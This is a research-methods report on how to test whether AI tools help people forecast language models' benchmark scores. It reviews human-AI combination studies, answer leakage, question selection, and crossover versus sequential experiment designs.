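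Today's assistants forecast better than those in the experiments. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the best AI forecasters trailed Metaculus' Pro forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by 0.26 points by summer 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar change on the institute's own test. Better assistants don't guarantee better human forecasts, though. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, found that teams of people and AI were no better than the best model alone at predicting which crowdfunding projects would raise the most money.

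Studies of how people already use AI can't replace an experiment. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for signs that language models had influenced forecasts on Metaculus and found none, but nobody had controlled who used a model, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually experienced. The paper recommends an experiment that gives AI to randomly chosen forecasters and not to others.

For score forecasts, such an experiment would also have to test how well a specialised tool searches for papers. The assistant in the largest experiment couldn't search, and the statistical models in the IARPA competition worked from series of past data. Benjamin and colleagues found that poor data was the main cause of those models' bad forecasts, and that covering fewer questions with better data would have worked better. A tool that collects scores from papers that use different prompts and marking rules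 could have the same problem, and its users would need to notice when it does.

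## Do people with a tool beat the tool alone?

In most experiments that compared people using an AI system with the system alone, the people did worse than the system, though better than people without it. None of these experiments involved forecasting AI models' scores, and Mittal and colleagues did not report the errors needed to make this comparison.

The comparison matters because people can improve just by always following a tool's advice. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that this works for anyone when the AI system is more accurate than people. Apart from ethical and legal reasons, it is then unclear why a person should be involved at all.

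### When meeting halfway helps

Suppose a model's true score is 50. The tool's forecast is off by 10 points and the person's is off by 20. The person then moves their forecast halfway towards the tool's.

| | Tool | Person | Halfway | Error of the halfway forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the same direction | 60 | 70 | 65 | 15 |
| Errors in opposite directions | 60 | 30 | 45 | 5 |

In the first case, the halfway forecast is 5 points better than the person's own but still 5 points worse than the tool's. No compromise would beat the tool, because every number between 60 and 70 is at least 10 points too high. In the second case, the errors partly cancel, so the halfway forecast beats both.

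Over many questions like these, the result depends on how often the two errors fall on opposite sides of the true score. If that happens half the time, the halfway forecasts are off by 10 points on average, the same as the tool's. Someone who moved two thirds of the way to the tool's forecast would do better, missing by 13.3 points in the first case and zero in the second, or 6.7 on average. But people rarely move that far. On the SAGE platform, they gave the model's forecast a weight of only 14%. With that weight, the person here would be off by 18.6 and 15.8 points, worse than the tool in both cases.

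Averaging two forecasts can't correct them when both are too high or both are too low, and some score forecasts are likely to be wrong in the same direction. When the true score is 1.5, as for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 in Nepali, almost any wrong forecast is too high. Forecasts of AI progress have tended to be too low, whoever made them. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did so in September.

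### What 106 experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The table gives the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Positive numbers mean people with AI did better.

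| People with AI, compared with | Effect (*g*) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, for choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

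The fourth row shows the main exception. When people alone were more accurate than the AI system, people using the system usually did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study. The AI system was right 73% of the time on both. People identified 81% of bird pictures correctly on their own and 90% with the system's help. They spotted fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time on their own and 69% with help, which was below the system's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this pattern arises because people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own answer, but they did not test this explanation.

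The comparison with "the better of the two" is slightly too strict, because researchers identify the better one only after the experiment, and it will sometimes have scored higher by luck. Luck probably doesn't explain a gap as large as −0.54. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* describes the same pattern in earlier face-matching studies, where people with AI help were never more accurate than the AI system.

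Forecasting scores is probably one of the less favourable cases for combining people with a tool. GPT-5's forecasts were more accurate than those of the seven researchers in the pilot by Park and colleagues, so people who adjusted GPT-5's forecasts might well have made them worse. Experts would be more likely than novices to improve the tool's forecasts if their own accuracy were closer to the tool's. However, unlike a choice between "fake" and "genuine", a numeric forecast lets people pick a value between their own and the tool's, which can be more accurate than either.

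The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn when to trust the AI system. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that only ten had conditions that told participants the right answers as they went along. When participants got both this feedback and explanations from the AI system, the effect of combining the two, compared with the better of the person or the AI system alone, was +0.30, though the range of plausible values included zero. With explanations but no feedback, it was −0.31. No experiment randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast. Mittal and colleagues' tool writes long explanations and their write-up mentions no feedback, so their participants may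 have been in the second situation.

### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers can measure over-reliance and under-reliance on advice if they know what each person would have answered without it. Among cases where the advice disagrees with that answer, over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept, and under-reliance is the share of correct advice that they reject.

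Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, estimated these shares from ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and whether offenders would be rearrested. People accepted only 34% of correct advice that contradicted them, an under-reliance of 66%. They accepted 20% of wrong advice. They usually kept their own answers, and were only slightly more willing to change them when the AI system was right.

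Berger and colleagues then used the same data to simulate a different procedure. One person and the AI system answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI system's answer, decides between them. In all ten datasets, this procedure was more accurate than giving people advice, and the overall difference was 4.45 percentage points.

Their averages allow a rough calculation of what happens in 100 typical cases.

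| Who is right at first | Cases | Right after advice | Right after a tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI | 56 | 56.0 | 56.0 |
| Only the AI | 21 | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| Only the person | 13 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 73.5 | 77.0 |

People alone would be right in 69 cases and the AI system alone in 77. Advice therefore made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the AI system alone, as in most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed. The tie-break made them as accurate as the AI system, but it required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. On these averages, separate judgments kept people from lowering the AI system's accuracy but did not raise it.

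By the same figures, to match the AI system people would need to accept about half of the correct advice, instead of a third, while still accepting only 20% of the wrong advice.

The tie-break procedure helped weaker performers most. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, it beat advice by 8 points for the least accurate third of people and by 1.9 points for the most accurate third. It can do worse than advice when people know almost nothing about the task. On one set of hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI system 87%, some forms of advice with explanations did better than the procedure.

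People can rely on a tool's score forecast to different degrees. If someone first forecasts 40, sees the tool's 60 and changes to 45, they have moved a quarter of the way. If the true score is 58, they should have moved nine tenths of the way, so they under-relied on the tool. If it is 35, any move towards the tool was over-reliance. Separate forecasts are also simpler to combine when they are numbers, because a formula can average them at a fixed weight without a second person. This kind of pooling may be more accurate than the person or the tool alone. In a medical diagnosis project, mixed groups of doctors and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because the two made different errors, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. Nobody has yet published such a test for score forecasts.

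### Giving people only the uncertain cases

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) beat an AI system by dividing the work between it and people. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The system searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with the majority verdict. The researchers kept that verdict when confidence was above 62% and used people's majority vote for the other 280 sentences.

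| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People only, majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI only | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people on the uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw its evidence on the uncertain sentences | 91.3% |

The division worked because people did better on the uncertain sentences, where their majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI system. The gains may be slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off from among those that gave the best results. Practice may also account for part of the last gain in the table. The people who saw the evidence worked in a later round, when some had more practice, and in a still later round the AI system and unaided people together reached 90.3%.

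The kind of help also mattered. Only one of nine versions of the assistant clearly improved individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. That version showed search results and quoted evidence but no verdict. Versions that also gave the AI system's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, people using them were less accurate than people with no assistant. Jain and colleagues count that loss as over-reliance.

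After more practice, the participants' unaided accuracy on all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and help stopped being useful. The evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the fullest version of the help, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. The participants were online workers, not professional fact-checkers, so this is only indirect evidence about experts. Still, it raises the possibility that an expert forecaster would do better with the papers a tool has found than with its numerical forecast.

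To divide score forecasts in this way, researchers would need to know when the tool is unreliable. On code generation, a poor match between the question and the available papers is a useful warning sign for Mittal and colleagues' tool. But across all six of their tasks, its MAE ranged only from 9.0 to 11.9 between the five grades of evidence, so the grade is a much weaker guide to the tool's accuracy on the other tasks. People would also have to be more accurate than the tool on the questions they took over, and those questions might be just as hard for people.

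### How good AI forecasters have become

People have less room to improve on AI forecasts as those forecasts become more accurate. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had likely matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its continuing test on real-world events and data series. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was slightly behind, but if it were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least that large 41% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equally accurate. On questions taken from prediction platforms, which often require judgment about one-off events, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median.

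In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' forecasts to clients, disputed the comparison. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated them. Good Judgment argues that superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts, and that teams do better than individuals. It also suspects that AI systems partly copy market odds, because GPT-4.5's forecasts in an earlier test had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. If so, AI systems may do worse at forecasting a model's score on a test nobody has run, because there is no market price to copy. The institute lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

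Metaculus' contests avoid some of these problems because the human forecasts are new each season. In the spring of 2026, its Pro forecasters could also see and discuss each other's forecasts, while Metaculus hid those forecasts from the AI systems. Wilson reports that in the summer, ten Pros led the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, but with a p-value of 0.935, this is not evidence of a real difference. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the Pros' probability for the actual outcome divided by the AI systems' probability for it. The Pros would lead by 0.26 points if they gave the actual outcome a probability of 50.13% and the AI systems gave it 50%. Four of the ten Pros individually beat every AI system, down from nine in the spring.

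The numeric questions are the closest to forecasting a model's score. The AI team was ahead on these by 3.47 points in the spring, although it was behind overall. There were fewer than 30 such questions, and Metaculus warns against reading much into the result.

Some of the Pros may have used AI themselves. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If the Pros did so, their near-tie with the AI systems is closer to a comparison of AI-assisted people with AI alone than it looks. In its analysis of the spring contest, Metaculus doesn't say how many did.

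### What a person can still add

A person can improve on a tool by overruling its occasional large misses, but the gain shrinks with each good forecast they overrule by mistake. Suppose that 90 of a tool's 100 forecasts are off by 9 points and ten are off by 60. Its MAE is 14.1, about the same as that of Mittal and colleagues' tool on code generation. If a person whose own forecasts are always off by 20 points replaces five of the ten large misses, the MAE falls to 12.1. Each good forecast they replace by mistake adds 11 points of error, so 18 such mistakes would use up almost all of the gain. This person can therefore catch only half of the large misses and still lower the MAE, as long as they wrongly overrule fewer than about one in five of the good forecasts.

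A person might notice a wrong source, such as a paper that doesn't exist or that tested something else. The fact-checking experiments come closest to testing this. When the AI system's verdict was wrong, people who saw its evidence but not its verdict were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unaided people. Chance could explain the difference. These people were judging whether sentences were true, however, and nobody has tested whether people catch wrong sources behind a score forecast.

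A tool's forecast might also mix up two metrics. Mittal and colleagues' benchmark includes translation scores in BLEU and in chrF++, which both measure how closely a translation matches a reference but give different numbers. If a tool used a score on one to predict a score on the other, its forecast could be far off even if it quoted a real paper correctly. An expert in translation might notice that the number was implausible for that metric, but no published experiment has tested whether experts catch such errors.

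No one has tested whether people notice when a tool confuses one model with another. Model names are easy to mix up. Two of the ten questions in Mittal and colleagues' human study asked about "Claude-3.5-Opus", but Anthropic released a Claude 3 Opus and a Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and no Claude 3.5 Opus. An expert might have asked which model the source had really tested, but a novice would probably have had no reason to doubt the name.

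De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, lists other weaknesses that a person might make up for. AI forecasters can't open some web pages that people can read, sometimes misapply probability, and miss connections that other forecasters would make. These observations come from practice rather than experiments. De Neufville expects the problem with web pages to be relatively easy to fix, so someone who checks a tool's work may need to look for different mistakes after each update.

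## Which questions should be asked, and how can the answers be kept hidden?

The same forecasting tool can look very useful or almost useless depending on which questions are asked, mainly because some questions have much more evidence available than others. Researchers also have to hide the answers from people and software, keep them out of training data, and check that they are correct.

### From search to inference

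The benchmark by Mittal and colleagues shows the difference across five grades of evidence, which they call scenarios. The table gives the MAE on code generation for their tool and for the single agent, according to what the searchable papers covered.

| What the papers cover | What the forecaster mainly has to do | Tool | Single agent | Tool's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The language and the model | Find the score and read it correctly | 7.9 | 12.0 | 4.1 |
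| The language, but only other models | Judge how this model compares with others | 14.4 | 23.5 | 9.1 |
| The model, in a similar language | Adjust a score from a related language | 8.5 | 12.0 | 3.5 |
| The model, only in distant languages | Adjust a score from an unrelated language | 20.2 | 21.8 | 1.6 |
| Neither | Infer from other models in other languages | 20.4 | 21.1 | 0.7 |

Questions mostly test search when both the language and the model are on record, and test inference when neither is. The tool led by 9.1 points when only the model was missing, but by less than a point when both were missing. Two studies of the same tool could therefore reach opposite conclusions if each used only one kind of question. The exact leads are uncertain because each row is based on about 25 questions.

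More evidence doesn't always mean a smaller error. On translation, the tool's error was 9.4 points when both the language and the model were on record, and 4.1 points when neither was. The questions differ between scenarios, so the scores in some scenarios may be easier to guess. Researchers should report errors separately for each scenario, next to the error of a simple rule on the same questions. Otherwise, a tool that only finds papers faster could be mistaken for one that reasons better.

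The human study lists a model and a language for each of its ten questions but not the scenario, so readers can't tell how far it tested search or inference. Most of the questions also seem to come from a single benchmark, by Raihan and colleagues. An easy way to avoid this is to limit how many results can come from any one paper or dataset, as Park and colleagues did.

### How answers leak

Leakage means that a forecaster can access the true answer through search, training data or the question itself. Park and colleagues first let GPT-5 use its built-in web search, and an audit found that roughly 70% of the papers containing the answers became identifiable. GPT-5 didn't necessarily read the answer in all of them, but its accuracy would no longer have shown how well it could forecast.

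They replaced the built-in search with their own, which searched arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, and blocked each question's source papers by their identifiers. This prevents the most direct way of finding the answer, but the search could still return a later paper that copies the score into its own table, because that paper has a different identifier.

Blocking papers can't remove what a model learned in training, so Park and colleagues also used papers from 2025, after GPT-5's training data ended. GPT-5's error was almost the same on these as on older papers, which suggests that it was not mainly recalling answers. The one hint of recall was that its most confident forecasts were more clearly its most accurate ones on the older papers, possibly because its training data included similar material.

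Their third remedy was to forecast results that search engines had not yet listed. From 5 to 23 September 2025, they collected newly posted papers and had the models forecast 79 results from 52 of them. They discarded any forecast for which the search found the source paper. GPT-5's error was again similar. Before their own paper was searchable, they also had GPT-5 forecast its average error in the study. It predicted 16.0 points, and the actual error was 14.7.

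These results already existed when GPT-5 forecast them, so the method would be less secure with human participants. An author, a reviewer or someone who reads new papers every day could know the score before any search engine lists it.

People can also remember a result. Wen and colleagues asked their researchers whether they had read about either of the two ideas in each pair, and dropped the three answers, out of 225, that came from people who had read about both. This check relies on people noticing that they recognise an idea, and it doesn't remove general hindsight, which may have helped the people who outperformed GPT-4o in the study by Wu and colleagues.

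The wording of a question can also reveal its answer. Park and colleagues had a language model write their test descriptions. The model was given the true score but told to leave out results and dataset names. When people checked 60 descriptions, none revealed the score and one failed the check on names. This is reassuring, but finding no revealed scores in 60 descriptions is still consistent with a leak rate of up to about 5%.

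Leakage is most misleading when it affects one condition more than another. In the human study, everyone was supposed to use the same restricted papers, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can search the web, and Mittal and colleagues do not explain how they prevented this. The chatbots may also have had newer training data than the specialised tool. The tool uses GPT-4.1, whose training data runs to June 2024, four months before Raihan and colleagues first posted their scores. A newer chatbot could have learned those scores in training. Either leak would have made the specialised tool's advantage over the ordinary chatbots look smaller.

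### Past dates or future results

A researcher can hide answers by restricting forecasters to information from before a certain date, or by asking about results that don't exist yet. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) takes the first approach. In its system, FABench, AI models answer 287 yes-or-no questions as if it were 1 July 2026. The questions cover subjects such as company earnings, elections and product launches rather than benchmark scores, but the method could work for benchmark scores too.

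The models can search an archive of about 20 million news pages saved before that date, along with old versions of 684 Wikipedia articles. This archive can't leak later information, but it lacks many company and government pages. FABench therefore adds live web search. A date filter isn't enough for live search, since an old page may have new text or a sidebar with today's headlines. A language model checks each page for later information without seeing the question or the answer.

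This reviewer withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. When it rechecked 3,087 pages with more reasoning, it found that 14 (0.5%) had revealed later information and got through. These leaks probably had little effect, because with the archive alone the eight models kept about four fifths of the average improvement they got with both sources, and some of the rest must have come from legitimate pages that the archive lacked.

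FABench also shows how to avoid choosing questions in hindsight. For scheduled events, it uses calendars published before the forecast date and sets numerical thresholds by a fixed rule, so the outcome can't influence them. However, Wang, Wang and Deng acknowledge that some questions in the first release were written with the outcomes visible. Score forecasts carry a similar risk, because someone who has seen the results could pick the surprising ones, such as DeepSeek-Coder-V2's score of 1.5 in Nepali.

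An archive of papers should also hold the version of each paper that was available on the forecast date, because researchers revise papers after posting them. For example, Raihan and colleagues posted their paper in October 2024 and revised it in January 2025.

However good the archive is, people can't forget what has happened since. A model whose training data ended in June 2026 can forecast as if it were July, but a person taking part in December has lived through the months in between. It is much safer to ask people about a test that nobody has run yet.

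| Method | What it mainly protects against | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Block the source paper | The tool finding the score | Other papers, training data, memory |
| Use papers newer than the model's training data | The model recalling the score | Search, people's memory |
| Search only an archive from before a past date | Search finding later information | People's memory, newer models' training data |
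| Forecast before search engines list the paper | Search and training data | Authors and early readers |
| Forecast before anyone runs the test | All of these | Nothing, until someone runs the test |

Forecasts of elections or company earnings can't be checked until the results come out. Benchmark scores are more convenient because researchers can collect forecasts and then run the test themselves. The amount of work depends on the task. Wen and colleagues used 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas from an earlier study, in which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. Testing an existing model on code in one more language takes only 164 prompts on the benchmark by Raihan and colleagues.

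### When the "true" score is wrong

Hiding an answer is useless if the answer is wrong or refers to a different test from the one the forecaster had in mind. The questions in the human study name a model and a natural language, but no benchmark or programming language. Raihan and colleagues found that GPT-4o averaged 73.8 across 204 natural languages when it wrote Python, 65.0 in Java and 47.7 in JavaScript. A correct forecast of the JavaScript result could therefore seem 26 points off if it were scored against the Python result. Peng and colleagues translated the same original problems separately, so a score on their benchmark could also differ.

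A better question would be, "What percentage of mHumanEval's 164 problems will DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (236 billion parameters) solve in Python, with one attempt at each and instructions machine-translated into Nepali?" The researchers would also need to specify the prompt template and the model's settings.

Converting every metric to a scale from 0 to 100 can also introduce errors. Mittal and colleagues multiply values between 0 and 1 by 100, which is right for a fraction such as 0.229. But a model that solves one of 164 problems scores 0.6%, and if someone records this as 0.6, the same rule turns it into 60. Mittal and colleagues checked their values by hand, and nothing indicates that they made this mistake, but a benchmark with many scores near zero is still worth checking for it.

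Scores on different metrics also aren't necessarily comparable, even when they use the same scale. The tool's average error was 12.7 points on accuracy-type metrics but 5.0 on BLEU, the translation measure, whose scores vary less. A study that mixes metrics should report results for each one separately, or a change in the mix of metrics could look like a change in forecasting skill.

Arithmetic can show which scores need checking. One attempt at each of 164 problems can produce only certain percentages. Solving two gives 1.2% and solving three gives 1.8%, so the 1.5% recorded for Nepali can't come from a single run. None of the eight published scores that match the human study's questions fits a whole number of solved problems either, assuming normal rounding to one decimal place. The scores could be averages over repeated runs, be based on a different number of problems, or contain a mistake.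 Anyone who uses them as answers should find out which explanation is correct.

Software that copies results from papers also makes mistakes. Wen and colleagues had a language model extract results and then paid 16 students to correct them. In each of four rounds, new checkers reviewed 400 random examples. The share of examples with the wrong winner fell from 11% in the first round to 2.5% in the last. At that rate, about 40 of the 1,585 pairs would still have the wrong winner.

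The most common mistake was to treat a higher number as better when lower was better. Attack success rate is especially confusing, because a high rate is a good result in a paper on attacks but a bad one in a paper on defences. Other results had wrong numbers, or numbers that didn't appear in the paper.

The error rate for numerical scores could be different, since a mistake about whether higher or lower is better may not affect the recorded number. But wrong numbers matter more when people are forecasting scores. If 11% of the recorded scores were off by an average of 30 points, they could change a study's MAE by up to 3.3 points, enough to hide a modest benefit from a tool. If only 2.5% were off by that much, the MAE could change by at most 0.75 points.

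### The model that never came out

The human study's two questions about "Claude-3.5-Opus", one in each phase, have no clear answer, because Anthropic planned the model but does not appear to have released it. The programmer and blogger Willison (2024) compared copies of Anthropic's list of models from October 2024. Claude 3.5 Opus was listed as coming "later this year" on 8 October, but was no longer on the list by 22 October. Willison also quotes a Bloomberg report in which an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had decided to show only available and benchmarked models. PromptLayer's *Everything we know* (2024), a software vendor's page with a later update, still described Claude 3.5 Opus as unreleased in July 2026.

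The name probably came from Raihan and colleagues, who used the companies' own interfaces and so presumably tested a real model under that name. The model could be Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which fits the shorter label "Claude3.5" in their results. Because the published names don't show which model it was, it is safest to leave both questions out of any accuracy analysis unless Raihan and colleagues can supply the exact model identifier.

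### Drawing, checking and locking a question set

Researchers could avoid most of these problems with the following procedure.

1. **Define the pool.** List every combination of model, language and test that the study is meant to cover, including combinations without published scores. Use the developer's exact model identifiers, and specify the prompt, the metric and the marking software.
2. **Save the evidence.** Choose a date and save the papers available on it. Have two people independently sort the combinations into the five evidence scenarios, using only those papers. They should note when a paper covers the same model family but a different version.
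3. **Draw the questions at random.** Draw separately within each scenario, with a limit on how many questions can come from one benchmark or paper. Nobody should swap a question for a more interesting one.
4. **Plan how to get the answers.** If possible, run the tests after forecasting ends, several times each, and use the average. If the study has to use published scores, two people should copy each one separately, along with its metric and scale, and check that the number is possible.
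5. **Look for leaks.** Put the questions to every AI system without search, and look for replies that repeat the source paper's figures. Then search for each source paper with every tool that participants will have. Remove a question if the source turns up, but never just because someone forecast it accurately, since that would also remove genuine skill.
6. **Lock the set.** Before the first forecast, record the final wording, the scenarios, the test settings and the rules for dropping a question. If the answers already exist, keep them in a separate file that nobody who deals with participants can open. Publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file.
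7. **Ask about prior knowledge.** After each forecast, ask participants whether they had seen the result or worked on the test. Apply the recorded rules to their replies before comparing any forecast with its true score.

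## How should the phases with and without the tool be arranged?

Most studies of score forecasting should use a crossover design, in which each participant works under every condition, in an order that varies between participants. This stops practice and easy questions from looking like benefits of the tool. The main weakness is that people may learn from the tool and then forecast better without it, which would make the tool look less helpful than it is.

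The table compares it with three simpler arrangements.

| Arrangement | Main strength | What can look like an effect of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Different people with and without the tool | Nobody carries anything from one condition into the other | Chance differences between the people |
| The same people, first without the tool and then with it | Compares each person with themselves | Practice, fatigue and easier questions |
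| The same question before and after seeing the tool's output | Shows how far each person moved towards the tool | The benefit of a second look |
| Crossover | Compares each person with themselves and balances practice and difficulty | Lasting effects of whichever condition came first |

Schoenegger and colleagues could put different people in each condition because they had 991 participants. In a study with eight participants, one unusually good forecaster could decide the result.

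### How a useless tool can seem to help

Suppose a tool has no effect on anyone's forecasts. People's typical error is 20 points on question set A and 12 on set B, because B is easier. If everyone answers A without the tool and then B with it, their error falls by 8 points, and the tool appears to have caused the entire drop. Mittal and colleagues arranged their two phases this way.

Swapping the sets for half of the participants removes the false gain.

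| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Set A: 20 | Set B: 12 |
| Group 2 | Set B: 12 | Set A: 20 |
| Average | 16 | 16 |

However, both groups still work without the tool first. If practice lowers everyone's error by 2 points in the second phase, the averages become 16 without the tool and 14 with it, so the useless tool again seems to help. Researchers can cancel the effect of practice by adding two groups that start with the tool.

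| Group | First phase | Second phase | Apparent gain from the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A without: 20 | B with: 10 | 10 |
| 2 | B without: 12 | A with: 18 | −6 |
| 3 | A with: 20 | B without: 10 | −10 |
| 4 | B with: 12 | A without: 18 | 6 |
| Average | | | 0 |

Counterbalancing means assigning questions and orders so that each condition gets the same mix of both. Groups 1 and 3 alone would also average zero, but everyone would then answer A first, so researchers couldn't tell whether people improved through practice or because B was easier. With all four groups, they can estimate the effects of practice and question difficulty separately. They should assign novices and experts to the groups separately, so that each order has the same share of both.

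### Skills that outlast the tool

Counterbalancing the order of the phases cancels practice effects only if people benefit equally from practice in either order. Suppose a tool lowers people's error from 16 points to 12, and people who have used it keep half of that improvement when they later work without it. People who start without the tool go from 16 to 12, a difference of 4 points. People who start with the tool have an error of 12 with it and then 14 without it, a difference of 2. Averaging the two groups gives an estimated effect of 3 points, when the true effect is 4.

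*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a large carry-over effect of this kind in cancer diagnosis. In the second of its two experiments, 240 medical trainees who were new to reading scans judged whether growths in 30 chest scans were cancerous. One group had an AI system's help with the first 15 scans and none with the last 15. That group was right on 87.7% of the last 15, compared with 77.8% for trainees who worked without AI throughout. The unaided trainees had judged the same first 15 scans, so ordinary practice can't explain the difference.

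A third group saw the AI system's output only in a 25-minute workshop before the test. The output showed just a highlighted growth and a probability of cancer. These trainees were right on 82.4% of the last 15 scans. Even brief training with a tool can therefore affect later unaided work.

If He and colleagues had used a crossover, half of the unaided answers would have come from people who had already used the AI system. Those answers would have been about 10 percentage points more accurate than if those people had never used it, raising the unaided average by about 5 points. In the first experiment, AI help during the test raised accuracy by 7.7 points, from 67.8% to 75.5%. A crossover could have reduced the measured size of a gain like that by about two thirds.

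Forecasters might learn from a tool in a similar way. Someone who sees it forecast a coding score of 5 for one rarely used programming language may stop guessing 50 for the next, even without the tool. Novices probably have more to learn than experts, so this carry-over could make a tool look less useful to novices than it is. The study by He and colleagues included only novices, and they caution that experts may respond differently.

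Carry-over can also make people worse. He and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which school students performed worse in mathematics after losing access to a chatbot that had given them complete solutions. In a crossover, such an effect would lower unaided accuracy and exaggerate the tool's benefit. He and colleagues suggest that their trainees learned because they could always see the scan next to the AI system's estimate and had to make the diagnosis themselves. A forecasting tool that shows its evidence might teach people more than one that gives only a number.

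Researchers can check for carry-over by comparing the groups in the first phase alone, before anyone has switched conditions. This comparison is less precise because it is between different people. They can also add a group that works without the tool in both phases, as He and colleagues did. This group's improvement shows the effect of practice. Comparing its second-phase results with those of people who have just lost the tool shows what those people learned from using it.

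Researchers can also protect the unaided answers by collecting them all first. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, five radiologists read 90 chest X-rays under four conditions and always began without AI, so nothing they learned from it could affect their unaided readings. However, practice may have improved their readings in all the later sessions.

Fatigue can also depend on which condition came first. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, novices worked much longer with the specialised tool than with chatbots. If a crossover were held in one sitting, those who started with the tool would reach the second phase much more tired than those who started with chatbots. Their forecasts without the tool would be less accurate, making it look better than it is. Holding the phases on different days avoids most of this problem.

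### Answering the same question twice

Researchers can instead ask for a forecast, show the tool's output and let the person revise. Both forecasts are then about the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions don't affect the comparison. The researchers also learn how far each person moved towards the tool's output, which they need to measure over-reliance.

If people forecast first without the tool and then with it, some of their improvement may come from thinking about the question again. Suppose their error is 20 points at first and 14 after they see the tool's forecast. If another group starts at 20 and reaches 18 by revising its answers without the tool, the tool accounts for only 4 of the 6 points.

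Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an initial number, works in the opposite direction. People who have already committed to a forecast may move less towards the tool's forecast than if they had seen it from the start. Counterbalancing can't remove this effect, because the unaided answer has to come first.

Radiologists often test software this way and call it a sequential design. Obuchowski, Meziane and colleagues (2010), in *What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection*, compared it with a crossover. In one of their two datasets, 19 people looked for polyps in scans of 100 patients' colons. With software, they detected 51.7% of the colon segments that contained polyps. Without it, they detected 46.5% in a separate session, but 48.7% when they answered just before seeing the software's marks. The software's measured benefit was therefore 5.2 percentage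 points in the crossover and 3.0 in the sequential design.

Obuchowski and colleagues conclude that the two designs give similar estimates. The margins of error overlap, but a benefit of 3.0 points is about 40% smaller than one of 5.2, which could matter to a buyer. The sequential design had the narrower margin of error. People's scores with the software correlated at 0.94 with the scores they had just given without it, and at 0.71 with those from the separate session. This difference may be due partly to anchoring and partly to people judging the same scan differently on different days.

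The better design depends on how people will use the tool. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance for makers of software that marks possible abnormalities on scans. It gives the sequential design as an example for software that clinicians consult only after their own reading, and a crossover as an example for software that is available from the start. People will probably open a forecasting tool before settling on a number, so a crossover is closer to real use.

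Researchers could also test the effect of the order. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis with a version of GPT-4, some doctors saw the model's opinion before giving their own, while others gave theirs first. The same comparison with forecasts of AI models' scores would show whether a tool should display its forecast immediately or only after users have entered their own.

### What forecasting studies can borrow from radiology

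In a typical radiology study, several readers judge the same cases with and without software. The FDA notes that having every reader judge every case gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. It recommends randomising readers, cases and conditions. It also recommends waiting at least four weeks before readers see the same cases again, so that they forget their earlier answers. This guidance is not binding, and companies can propose a different gap if they have data to support it.

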